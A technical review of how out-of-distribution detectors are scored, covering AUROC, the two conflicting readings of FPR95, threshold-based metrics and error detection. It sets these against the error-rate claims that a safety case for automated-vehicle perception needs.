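# Metrics for out-of-distribution detectors and the error rates a safety case needs

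## How out-of-distribution detectors are scored, and what a safety case claims

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a software component that estimates whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Inputs that resemble it are called in-distribution (ID), and the rest, such as an object of an unknown class or unfamiliar weather, are OOD. Automated vehicles use machine-learning models for perception, which means working out what surrounds the car from the signals of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). A perception model tends to make more errors on OOD inputs, often with high confidence. An OOD detector is one type of runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside a model in operation and can reject its output.

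Researchers compare OOD detectors on benchmarks, which are sets of test images of known origin, and mostly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. Engineers who want to put a vehicle on the road need to estimate how often a dangerous error gets past the detector per hour of driving. Converting benchmark scores into that estimate takes several steps, most of which require information that the benchmark does not contain.

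### From a score to an alarm

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road. The perception model was trained on Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, and assigns every pixel of a camera image to one of a fixed list of classes. Dogs are not on the list, so any label the model gives those pixels is wrong. If it labels the dog a person, the car brakes anyway, but if it labels the dog road surface, the car may drive on. Running the same model again will not help, because it has no class for dogs. The vehicle therefore needs a response that works without knowing what the object is, such as slowing down or asking a human operator to take over.

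An OOD detector should trigger that response. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a vehicle architecture in which an anomaly monitor looks for unknown objects in the scene and a separate function monitor compares several perception pipelines by vote. A flag from either monitor also starts a recording, which developers can use to improve the system.

The detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Many detectors derive the score from the perception model's own output. A classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which converts its internal values into one probability per class. The largest of these probabilities tends to be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so one minus the largest probability can serve as a measure of how unusual the input is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*,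 a benchmark for image classifiers, write the rule with S(x) for the score of input x and λ for the threshold: the detector declares x out-of-distribution if S(x) ≥ λ, and in-distribution otherwise.

Engineers have to choose λ. A low value catches more dogs but also raises alarms on ordinary pedestrians in unusual coats. In their discussion of emergency braking, Ferreira and colleagues note that stopping the car for every object it senses would be too conservative. Fixing λ sets the detector's operating point, which is a specific pair of miss rate and false-alarm rate.

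### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Each input is either OOD or ID, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. Two of these are errors, a miss (an OOD input without an alarm) and a false alarm (an alarm on an ID input). The statistical names for the four outcomes depend on which class counts as "positive", and OOD detection researchers have never agreed on this.

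| What happens | Name if OOD is positive | Name if ID is positive |
|---|---|---|
| OOD input, alarm | true positive (TP) | true negative (TN) |
| OOD input, no alarm (miss) | false negative (FN) | false positive (FP) |
| ID input, alarm (false alarm) | false positive (FP) | false negative (FN) |
| ID input, no alarm | true negative (TN) | true positive (TP) |

Three ratios follow from these counts:

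- The true positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of positive inputs that the detector classifies as positive. Another name for it is recall.
- The false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of negative inputs that the detector wrongly classifies as positive.
- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of the detector's positive verdicts that are correct.

The first two ratios are each computed from a single class, so they don't change with the mix of ID and OOD inputs, but precision does.

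Each threshold λ gives one pair of TPR and FPR. Plotting TPR against FPR across all values of λ produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. That area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and one that separates the classes completely gets 100%. Swapping which class is called positive doesn't change AUROC, as long as the direction of the score is also reversed. AUROC summarises all thresholds, so it doesn't describe performance at the one a vehicle would use. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, the one where the true positive rate is 95%.

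### The two readings of FPR95

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced a detector named ODIN and counted ID images as positive. A true positive rate of 95% therefore means that 95% of ID images pass and the other 5% cause false alarms. FPR95, the false positive rate at that setting, is the share of OOD images that also pass, so it is a miss rate. In their leading example, the network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the OOD images came from TinyImageNet. ODIN lowered FPR95 from the older method's 34.7% to 4.3%.

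Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive. At a true positive rate of 95%, a detector therefore catches 95% of OOD images and misses 5%, and FPR95 is the false-alarm rate, the share of normal images flagged as OOD. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the same benchmark, counted ID images as positive, so FPR95 kept its name but changed its meaning between versions.

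Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, reviewed the literature and found that some papers report FPR95 as a false-alarm rate, others report it as a miss rate, and some don't say which. They conclude that the two are different metrics. For one of the detectors they simulated, the false-alarm version was 46% and the miss version was 80%.

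Later papers still define FPR95 inconsistently. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical images, treats OOD as the positive class but defines FPR95 at the point where 95% of the ID data are correctly classified, which follows the opposite convention. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines the metric as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID, which is a miss rate, but in the same passage describes it as an indication of false alarms. Anyone comparing published figures has to check whether each paper fixed the 95% on ID or OOD data.

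An example shows how far apart the two readings can be. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is then normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.224. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(0.4 / 0.224) = Φ(1.79) ≈ 0.963, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

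The FPR95 thresholds follow from the fact that 95% of a normal distribution lies below its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. With ID as positive, 95% of ID inputs must score below the threshold, so λ = 1.645 × 0.2 ≈ 0.329. This is 0.71 standard deviations below the OOD mean, so Φ(−0.71) ≈ 24% of OOD inputs fall under it. With OOD as positive, 95% of OOD inputs must score above the threshold, so λ = 0.4 − 1.645 × 0.1 ≈ 0.236. This is 1.18 standard deviations above the ID mean, so about 12% of ID inputs exceed it.

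| Positive class | Threshold λ | False alarms among ID inputs | Misses among OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.329 | 5% | 24% (this is FPR95) |
| OOD | 0.236 | 12% (this is FPR95) | 5% |

A second detector, with the two standard deviations swapped, would have the same AUROC of 0.963, but its FPR95 would be 12% with ID as positive and 24% with OOD as positive. The detector with the better FPR95 therefore depends on which class is treated as positive.

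The same example shows how much precision depends on the mix of inputs. With OOD as the positive class and λ set to 0.329, the detector catches 76% of OOD inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of ID inputs. If half of all inputs are OOD, 94% of the alarms are correct, but if one input in a thousand is OOD, only 1.5% are. Benchmark designers choose this mix, but on the road it depends on where and when the car drives.

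A developer can find the 0.329 threshold from ID data alone, but finding the 0.236 threshold requires scores for OOD inputs. Nobody has collected most of the OOD inputs a vehicle will meet. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on either ID data or a separate validation set of OOD images, then keeping it the same for every test.

### What a safety case claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. To build one, engineers start from safety requirements for the whole system, work out how each component could contribute to a hazard, and derive requirements for that component (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). Someone has to approve the case before deployment, and the operator has to keep it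 valid for as long as the system runs. Every claim in it applies only within the operational design domain, the conditions the engineers designed the system for. For example, a safety case for a car built for the European market does not cover Chinese traffic signs.

Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for the detector itself, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". This is sensible, but the requirement is ambiguous unless it says whether OOD or ID is the positive class. If the false positive rate must be at most 15% at a true positive rate of 95%, the first detector in the example above passes when OOD is the positive class and fails when ID is.

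Even an unambiguous requirement of this kind is not yet a safety claim. Hodge and colleagues warn against treating recall or accuracy as a level of safety, and note that a system that performs correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. At ten camera frames a second, a 1% error rate means 360 wrong frames an hour. Their effect on safety depends on which frames they are and what the car is doing at the time.

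The safety case needs to claim, roughly, that hazardous errors occur no more than a stated number of times per operating hour in a given environment, with the detector set to a given threshold. A hazardous error is a perception error that can lead to harm in the situation where it occurs.

Three documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, set the framework for such claims in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as built but whose specification or performance is insufficient, such as a model with no class for dogs. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to AI components and leaves the detailed safety argument to each project.

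### Four conversions between a benchmark score and a safety claim

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, illustrate the gap with two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template. The first is that the vehicle crashes at most 89 times per million miles. The second is that its object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template includes no argument linking the object detector's performance to the crash rate. For an OOD detector, such an argument has to make four conversions.

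1. From unfamiliar to wrong. A benchmark measures how well the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs, while the safety case is about wrong predictions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call the first at best a rough proxy for the second, since a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones.
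2. From image to object. The standard benchmarks score whole images, each with a single label. A street scene holds many objects at once, and the vehicle has to respond to each of them. An image can look ordinary as a whole and still contain the dog.
3. From error to hazard. Salay and colleagues point out that failing to detect a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while the same failure far away may be harmless.
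4. From proportion to hourly rate. A percentage of test cases becomes a rate only when one knows how often such cases occur in an hour of driving.

As a formula, the hourly rate of hazardous errors that get past the detector is

N × P(error) × P(no alarm | error) × P(hazard | error, no alarm),

where N is the number of objects the car encounters per hour and the vertical bar means "given". With ID as the positive class, FPR95 estimates P(no alarm | OOD image), at a threshold that produces false alarms on 5% of ID images. This resembles the third factor, but it has a different condition after the bar, and the other three factors have to come from elsewhere.

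Salay and colleagues work through a simple case in which a car with a lidar object detector, but no OOD detector, approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. They bound the probability of a crash by multiplying how often this scenario occurs, how often a dangerous sequence of perception misses occurs within it, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. A single miss does no harm because a tracking component keeps the stopped car in memory until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Physical analysis and simulation showed that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second, can be enough to cause a collision. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in the approach.

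Salay and colleagues tested the detector on street scenes from the KITTI dataset. It missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. Adding a 99% confidence margin for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses in successive frames are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses in one approach is then at most about 1 in 10,000. They assume that there is one approach every 500 metres and that every dangerous sequence of misses ends in a crash. This gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours.

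That figure is an upper bound, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the crowded scenes. Their measured miss rate was the lower of the two, but the confidence margin is wide because there were only 67 frames.

The assumption of independence works in the other direction, making the bound lower. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once is likely to keep missing it. In the extreme case, where the detector misses some cars in every frame and the others in none, the bound for uncrowded scenes would rise from about 1 in 87,000 approaches to about 1 in 15. An OOD detector ought to flag these same unusual cars, so estimating how much risk it removes would require frame-by-frame test data on them over whole approaches.

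## AUROC and FPR95 on image benchmarks

Researchers still score OOD detectors much as they did in 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel published *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They proposed the largest softmax probability as a detection score, along with a way to test it. They took a classifier trained on one public dataset and mixed that dataset's test images with images from another. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, the OOD images came from SUN, a collection of scene photographs. Because the datasets were public, anyone could repeat the test. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and notes that earlier work on anomaly detection had often relied on poor or proprietary data.

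Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare, because a detector that always predicts the common class scores well. The rates of misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold depend on how one trades off the two errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore chose AUROC, which requires no threshold. Their softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 95% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SUN images. In a footnote, they rate 90% or more as "excellent", on a scale they call debatable and imprecise.

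They also warned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other, so they reported a second metric, AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, which was between 48% and 80% in their image experiments.

Liang and colleagues added FPR95 a year later with ODIN, a detector with two adjustable parameters. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images and chose the parameter values that gave the lowest FPR95 on them. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but each published figure still comes from a detector tuned on the same kind of OOD image it was tested on.

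OpenOOD v1.5 keeps AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 but sets stricter rules for testing. Zhang and colleagues tune every detector on OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test. They also drop two of the datasets used in the ODIN experiments, because visible artefacts in the resized images made detection trivial. Under these rules, and with different networks, ODIN has a lower AUROC than the softmax baseline on near-OOD images (those that are hard to tell from the training classes) in all four of their benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, ODIN scores 82.9% and the baseline scores 88.0%. They use AUROC to tune the detectors and to rank them in their main results, and describe the threshold λ only as "case-dependent".

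The protocol remains standard in 2026. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on OOD detection in graph data, uses the same three metrics on the grounds that they don't require choosing a threshold. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also uses AUROC and FPR95, although its interpretation of FPR95 is the opposite of that in the first paper.

### The case for leaving the threshold open

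Benchmarks avoid fixing a threshold because the right one depends on the application, which the developer of a new scoring method doesn't know in advance. A photo-sorting program can tolerate more misses than a car, and a car with a human operator on call can handle more false alarms than one without. If every paper picked its own threshold, readers couldn't tell whether a lower miss rate came from a better score or a more cautious threshold. A ranking metric removes that ambiguity and lets the engineer choose the threshold λ later.

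Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, give this defence a mathematical form. They consider a classifier that will face unknown costs. Let c, between 0 and 1, be the relative cost of a miss, so that at c = 0.5 a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. They calculate the loss averaged over all values of c, and show that the result depends on how the user sets the threshold. Suppose the user adjusts it so that the share of inputs flagged equals c. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the average loss is then

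1/3 − (2 × AUROC − 1)/4,

so a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. Other ways of setting the threshold lead to other metrics. In their example, model A has an AUROC of 0.79 and model B one of 0.67. With the adjustable threshold, A's expected loss is 0.188 and B's is 0.248. With a threshold fixed at 0.5, A's loss is 0.510 and B's is 0.375, so the model with the lower AUROC is the better choice.

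The result supports AUROC for a user who moves the threshold over the whole range, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. A vehicle normally runs at one threshold, and it can use only the part of that range where it flags little, since a car that flags 30% of what it sees is useless whatever the relative costs of its errors. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed threshold λ, the expected loss over a uniform range of costs is the error rate at λ. Their theory therefore supports using AUROC to compare scoring methods whose use is undecided, and error rates at λ once λ is chosen.

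### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC doesn't show how sensitive a detector is to the choice of threshold λ. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If nearly all ID images score just below 0.50 and nearly all OOD images just above it, AUROC is almost perfect, but a small shift in lighting could move thousands of images across the threshold. A wide gap between the two groups' scores would make such errors less likely.

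Their proposed metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), rewards that gap. With OOD as the positive class and scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against λ and average the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2

AUFPR is the area under the false-alarm curve, and AUFNR is the area under the miss curve. Lower is better for both, and a detector that scores every ID image 0 and every OOD image 1 has an AUFPR and AUFNR of 0. In one comparison, two models had clearly better AUTC than the others because their scores separated the classes widely, while another model ranked last on AUTC despite an AUROC of over 95%.

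AUTC has a simpler form that makes it easier to judge. An ID image with score s causes a false alarm at every threshold up to s, so the area under the false-alarm curve equals the average ID score. By the same reasoning, the area under the miss curve is one minus the average OOD score. AUTC is therefore

(average ID score + 1 − average OOD score) / 2,

which is also the loss that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derive for a user who draws the threshold at random from the score range. No engineer sets a threshold that way, and because only the two averages count, AUTC can put a worse detector first. Here are two invented ones:

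| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | all 0.2 | all 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Detector B | 90% at 0, 10% at 1 | 90% at 1, 10% at 0 | 90% | 0.10 |

Detector A makes no errors at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6. Detector B misses 10% of OOD images and raises false alarms on 10% of ID images at every threshold, yet it has the better AUTC. Stretching A's scores so that 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1 would reduce its AUTC to 0 without making it better at separating the classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the metric depends on how scores are scaled and that it weights the two kinds of error equally.

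The objection to AUROC seems to me sounder than the remedy.

 

A detector has to use one threshold for all inputs, and a metric that allows each test set its own best threshold cannot test whether a single threshold works across them. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, considers AUTC. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), on visual anomaly detection, lists "threshold transfer", whether a threshold calibrated on one set of images still works on another, among the properties that AUROC does not measure, but leaves most of that evaluation to later work.

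### Scores in 2026

Scores depend heavily on the OOD images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test set from images that human labellers had put in the wrong class in ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An earlier project had rechecked its 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators checked these using reverse image search and descriptions from an AI model. They kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray".

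Rozumnyi and colleagues count ID images as positive, so their FPR95 is the fraction of OOD images that the detector misses. They combined eight conventional classifiers with 21 detectors, and the best pairing had an FPR95 of 64.4%. Models that match images to text did better when given extra labels for things outside the 1,000 classes. The best of these had an FPR95 of about 51%, using a list that included a language model's suggestions for near relatives of each class. FPR95 fell to 6.0% when the extra labels were the correct names of the objects in the test, but that requires knowing in advance which objects will appear.

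For one of the classifiers, EVA02-L, they also ran the 21 detectors on older test sets and reported the best result on each:

| OOD test set | AUROC | FPR95 (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| IN1k-OOD | 83.3% | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 65.0% |

The same classifier misses 1% of one kind of OOD image and 65% of another, so a safety case cannot use a benchmark miss rate as the miss rate on the road without an argument that the images are alike. AUROC and miss rate are also only loosely linked. In the last two rows, AUROC is slightly higher on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on IN1k-OOD, yet the miss rate is 17 points higher. With only 655 images, the miss rate is uncertain by up to 3.9 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

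The choice of metric can also change which detector looks best. The same detector had the best AUROC and the best FPR95 for only seven of the 16 models that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested without extra labels. Some of the disagreements are between close variants of one method, so choosing by the wrong metric may make little practical difference.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, offer better evidence for the defenders of AUROC, although their data are not images. They trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft, then introduced nine types of anomaly, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and gradual changes in how the craft moves. They tested eight detectors on the craft's position, speed and other state data. For eight of the nine anomaly types, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest FPR95.

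In a part of their experiment that resembles deployment, they calibrated each detector's threshold on normal flights only and recorded how many time steps passed between the start of the anomaly and the first alarm, up to a maximum of 334. The detector with the best average AUROC, which compares each movement with a learned model of the craft's dynamics, took 272 steps on average. When the simulated craft's movements were scaled up, it had an AUROC of 0.927 and raised its first alarm after 297 steps, while a detector based on simple statistics over a short time window had an AUROC of 0.899 and raised its first alarm after 27.

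Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to the slow detector's threshold, which was the highest score seen on held-out normal data. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile, so a looser rule might have made the slow one much faster, but with more false alarms. FPR95 did not reveal the problem because, with OOD as the positive class, its threshold comes from the anomalous scores.

### False alarms per hour

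Papers that count in-distribution (ID) images as positive report FPR95 at the threshold where the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of ID images. An excellent FPR95 of 1.2% means that the detector misses 1.2% of out-of-distribution images at that threshold. In a car processing 10 ordinary frames a second, the same threshold would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

Suppose that one frame in the hour is hazardous and the detector catches it. The car then gets 1,801 alarms, of which one is correct, a precision of 0.06%. This is the base-rate effect. When an event is rare enough, even a small false-alarm rate on ordinary cases produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Since the detector already catches the hazardous frame, only a lower false-alarm rate can improve precision. For half the alarms to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about one in 36,000.

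AUROC gives little indication of whether a detector can work at such a rate. In the earlier FPR95 example, the two detectors' ID scores have a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. A false-alarm rate of one in 36,000 puts the threshold 4.03 standard deviations above the ID mean.

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| FPR95 with OOD as positive (false alarms) | 12% | 24% |
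| Threshold for one false alarm an hour | 0.806 | 0.403 |
| OOD frames caught at that threshold | 0.002% | 49% |

The second detector catches about half of the OOD frames and the first catches almost none, yet they have the same AUROC and the first scores better on this version of FPR95. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, especially far from the mean, so the exact figures mean little. But the far tail of the ID distribution determines how a detector performs on the road, and that tail contributes almost nothing to AUROC.

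Some researchers now start from the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) reports the share of anomalies caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because somebody has to process each alarm from a fleet of automated vehicles. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.861 and caught 27% of anomalies at that rate. A detector making 10 decisions a second would still raise 360 false alarms an hour.

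### Why frames are not separate trials

The figure of 1,800 is a count of frames, and frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If a reflection on a wet road pushes the score over the threshold, the score will probably stay there until the car has passed the reflection, so false alarms come in runs. If the average run lasts two seconds, the 1,800 frames amount to 90 separate interruptions, or one every 40 seconds.

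Hazards also span consecutive frames. An object that stays in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames, and the detector may need to flag only a few of them. If each frame had an independent 50% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all 30 would be about one in a billion. If misses persist from frame to frame, as with the unusual cars in Salay and colleagues' calculation, the chance could be close to 50%. Counting events instead of frames doesn't remove the base-rate effect. One correct alarm among 90 false ones is still a precision of 1.1%.

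Correlation does help with brief errors. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes fire detectors that react to clouds and steam. Its system confirms an event only after it has persisted over several consecutive frames. In *LSRE* (2025), filtering a risk detector's output over time cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98% during 30 minutes of normal driving in a simulator. The recording contained no hazards, so the test did not measure how much filtering would delay a real alarm. Waiting for five frames at 10 frames a second takes half a second, about as long as the interruption of braking that Salay and colleagues found could cause a collision.

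Using more frames helps less when errors persist from one frame to the next. *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for a 3D object detector, can use up to eight frames. At 95% recall, its false-alarm rate fell from 82.6% with one frame to 77.4% with eight. AUROC varied by only 0.005 between windows of two and eight frames, so it barely reflected the benefit of a longer window.

For a continuous stream, false alarms are naturally measured in time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses the mean time to a false alarm, which is the average time the monitor runs under normal conditions before raising one. The user sets a limit on false alarms, and the method is designed to minimize detection delay within that limit.

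*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor on real driving recordings and counts its false alarms as events. The monitor predicts whether a driving program's planned path will bring the car too close to another road user, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. A run of consecutive alarms counts as one event, and it is false if no such conflict occurs during the run or in the three seconds after it. The better version of the monitor has an AUROC of just over 90% with each of four driving programs, which is "excellent" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. It detects 34% to 54% of the conflicts at one false-alarm event every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds.

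These conflicts are in planned paths that the car never drove. A new one appears every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than it would in a roadworthy system. Xiong and colleagues consider one false alarm an hour relevant to deployment, but they could not test their monitor at that rate because their validation data contain only 50 minutes of driving.

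## Detecting unfamiliar inputs versus detecting wrong predictions

Even a perfect OOD detector would accept some familiar inputs that the model gets wrong and reject some unfamiliar inputs that it gets right. The first of the four conversions, from unfamiliar to wrong, therefore introduces errors however good the detector is.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly. When they brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Suppose a test contains 10,000 original images and 10,000 images from the second step, and a perfect OOD detector rejects every brightened image and accepts every original one:

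| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original image (accepted) | 9,370 | 630 |
| Brightened image (rejected) | 5,520 | 4,480 |

The detector has an AUROC of 100%, yet it discards 5,520 correct predictions and accepts 630 wrong ones. As an error detector, it has a recall of 88% and a precision of 45%. In a car, discarding correct predictions would cause the car to slow down for no reason, and the 630 accepted errors would reach the driving software without a warning.

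### Out-of-model-scope detection

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. Any other input is out-of-model-scope, and a perfect monitor rejects exactly those inputs. Replacing the network changes its scope, while the line between ID and OOD data stays where it was. The detectors themselves can stay the same, since only the label that the test compares them with changes.

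This definition also avoids having to decide whether an image from the first brightening step, where the network is still right four times out of five, should count as OOD. That is unclear, but it is easy to check whether the prediction was correct if someone has labelled the image.

Other papers have adopted the term "out-of-model-scope", with some variation in its definition. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, uses the definition above. Dario and colleagues describe the scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, which also suits models that output a measurement and are never exactly right. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out-of-model-scope if the model's internal representation lacks the features its output relies on. A detection rate under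 this last definition doesn't measure the fraction of wrong predictions that a detector catches.

### Testing OOD detectors on model errors

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters in practice, using three ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 combinations.

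They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels as its outputs. When the OOD images came from new classes, it never rejected a correct prediction, because the network has no correct label for those images. Its median recall of errors was still below 93%, so in most of these cases it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. Recall was lower when the OOD inputs were altered images or attacks, and many of the predictions it rejected were correct.

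These recall figures depend on the mix of images. For a network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images, a perfect detector of new classes catches 94% of all errors if half the images show new classes. If only one image in a hundred shows a new class, the detector catches 14% of errors, because most errors are then on familiar images. Ordinary driving is probably closer to the second case.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of the network's internal values for each class during training and rejects anything outside that range. It clearly had the highest recall for model errors but not for OOD images. A developer who chose by OOD results could therefore pick the wrong monitor. For the other five, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, which an engineer could find only with labelled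 examples of what the monitor should reject.

They also tested fitting monitors only to training images that the network classifies correctly, whereas developers normally use all the training data. One CIFAR-10 network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these were outliers that stretched the ranges Outside-the-Box records. Leaving out misclassified images takes almost no extra effort, and it raised the mean recall of errors for a simple version of this monitor from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimals, although a statistical test found it slightly worse.

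### Four fields with separate tests

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) observes that four research fields claim to catch a classifier's errors but rarely compare their methods with one another.

| Field | Usual test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones | Ignores the classifier's accuracy |
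| OOD detection | AUROC for separating new classes from familiar ones | Ignores errors on familiar classes |
| Selective classification | Error rate among accepted predictions | Mostly uses familiar data |
| Predictive uncertainty quantification | Quality of the predicted probabilities | Excludes monitors that don't output class probabilities |

Some misclassification monitors require changes to how the classifier is trained, which alter the errors it makes. If these changes make the classifier worse by adding errors that are easy to spot, the monitor may get a higher AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues therefore wanted one score that covers both the classifier's accuracy and the monitor's ability to find the remaining errors. They chose the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which was already used in selective classification.

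Coverage is the share of predictions that the monitor accepts, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces coverage and should also reduce risk. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

Suppose a classifier makes five predictions, two of them wrong, and two monitors rank the predictions from most to least trustworthy. Monitor A ranks a wrong prediction first, then the three right ones, then the other wrong one. Monitor B ranks a right prediction first, then the two wrong ones, then the other two right ones.

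| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Risk with A | Risk with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Average (AURC) | | 50% | 41% |

By this measure B is the better monitor.

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC in FD-Shifts, a benchmark of six datasets, including wildlife photographs and medical images. It tests monitors on familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes (such as an unseen breed of a known animal) and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across this range. OOD detection methods did best mainly on new classes that look very different from the training data.

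Their results for one classifier trained on CIFAR-10 show the pattern. The alternative to softmax here is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the classifier's internal features for an image lie from those of the training classes.

| Test images | AURC × 1,000, softmax | AURC × 1,000, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Corrupted | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 208 | 185 |

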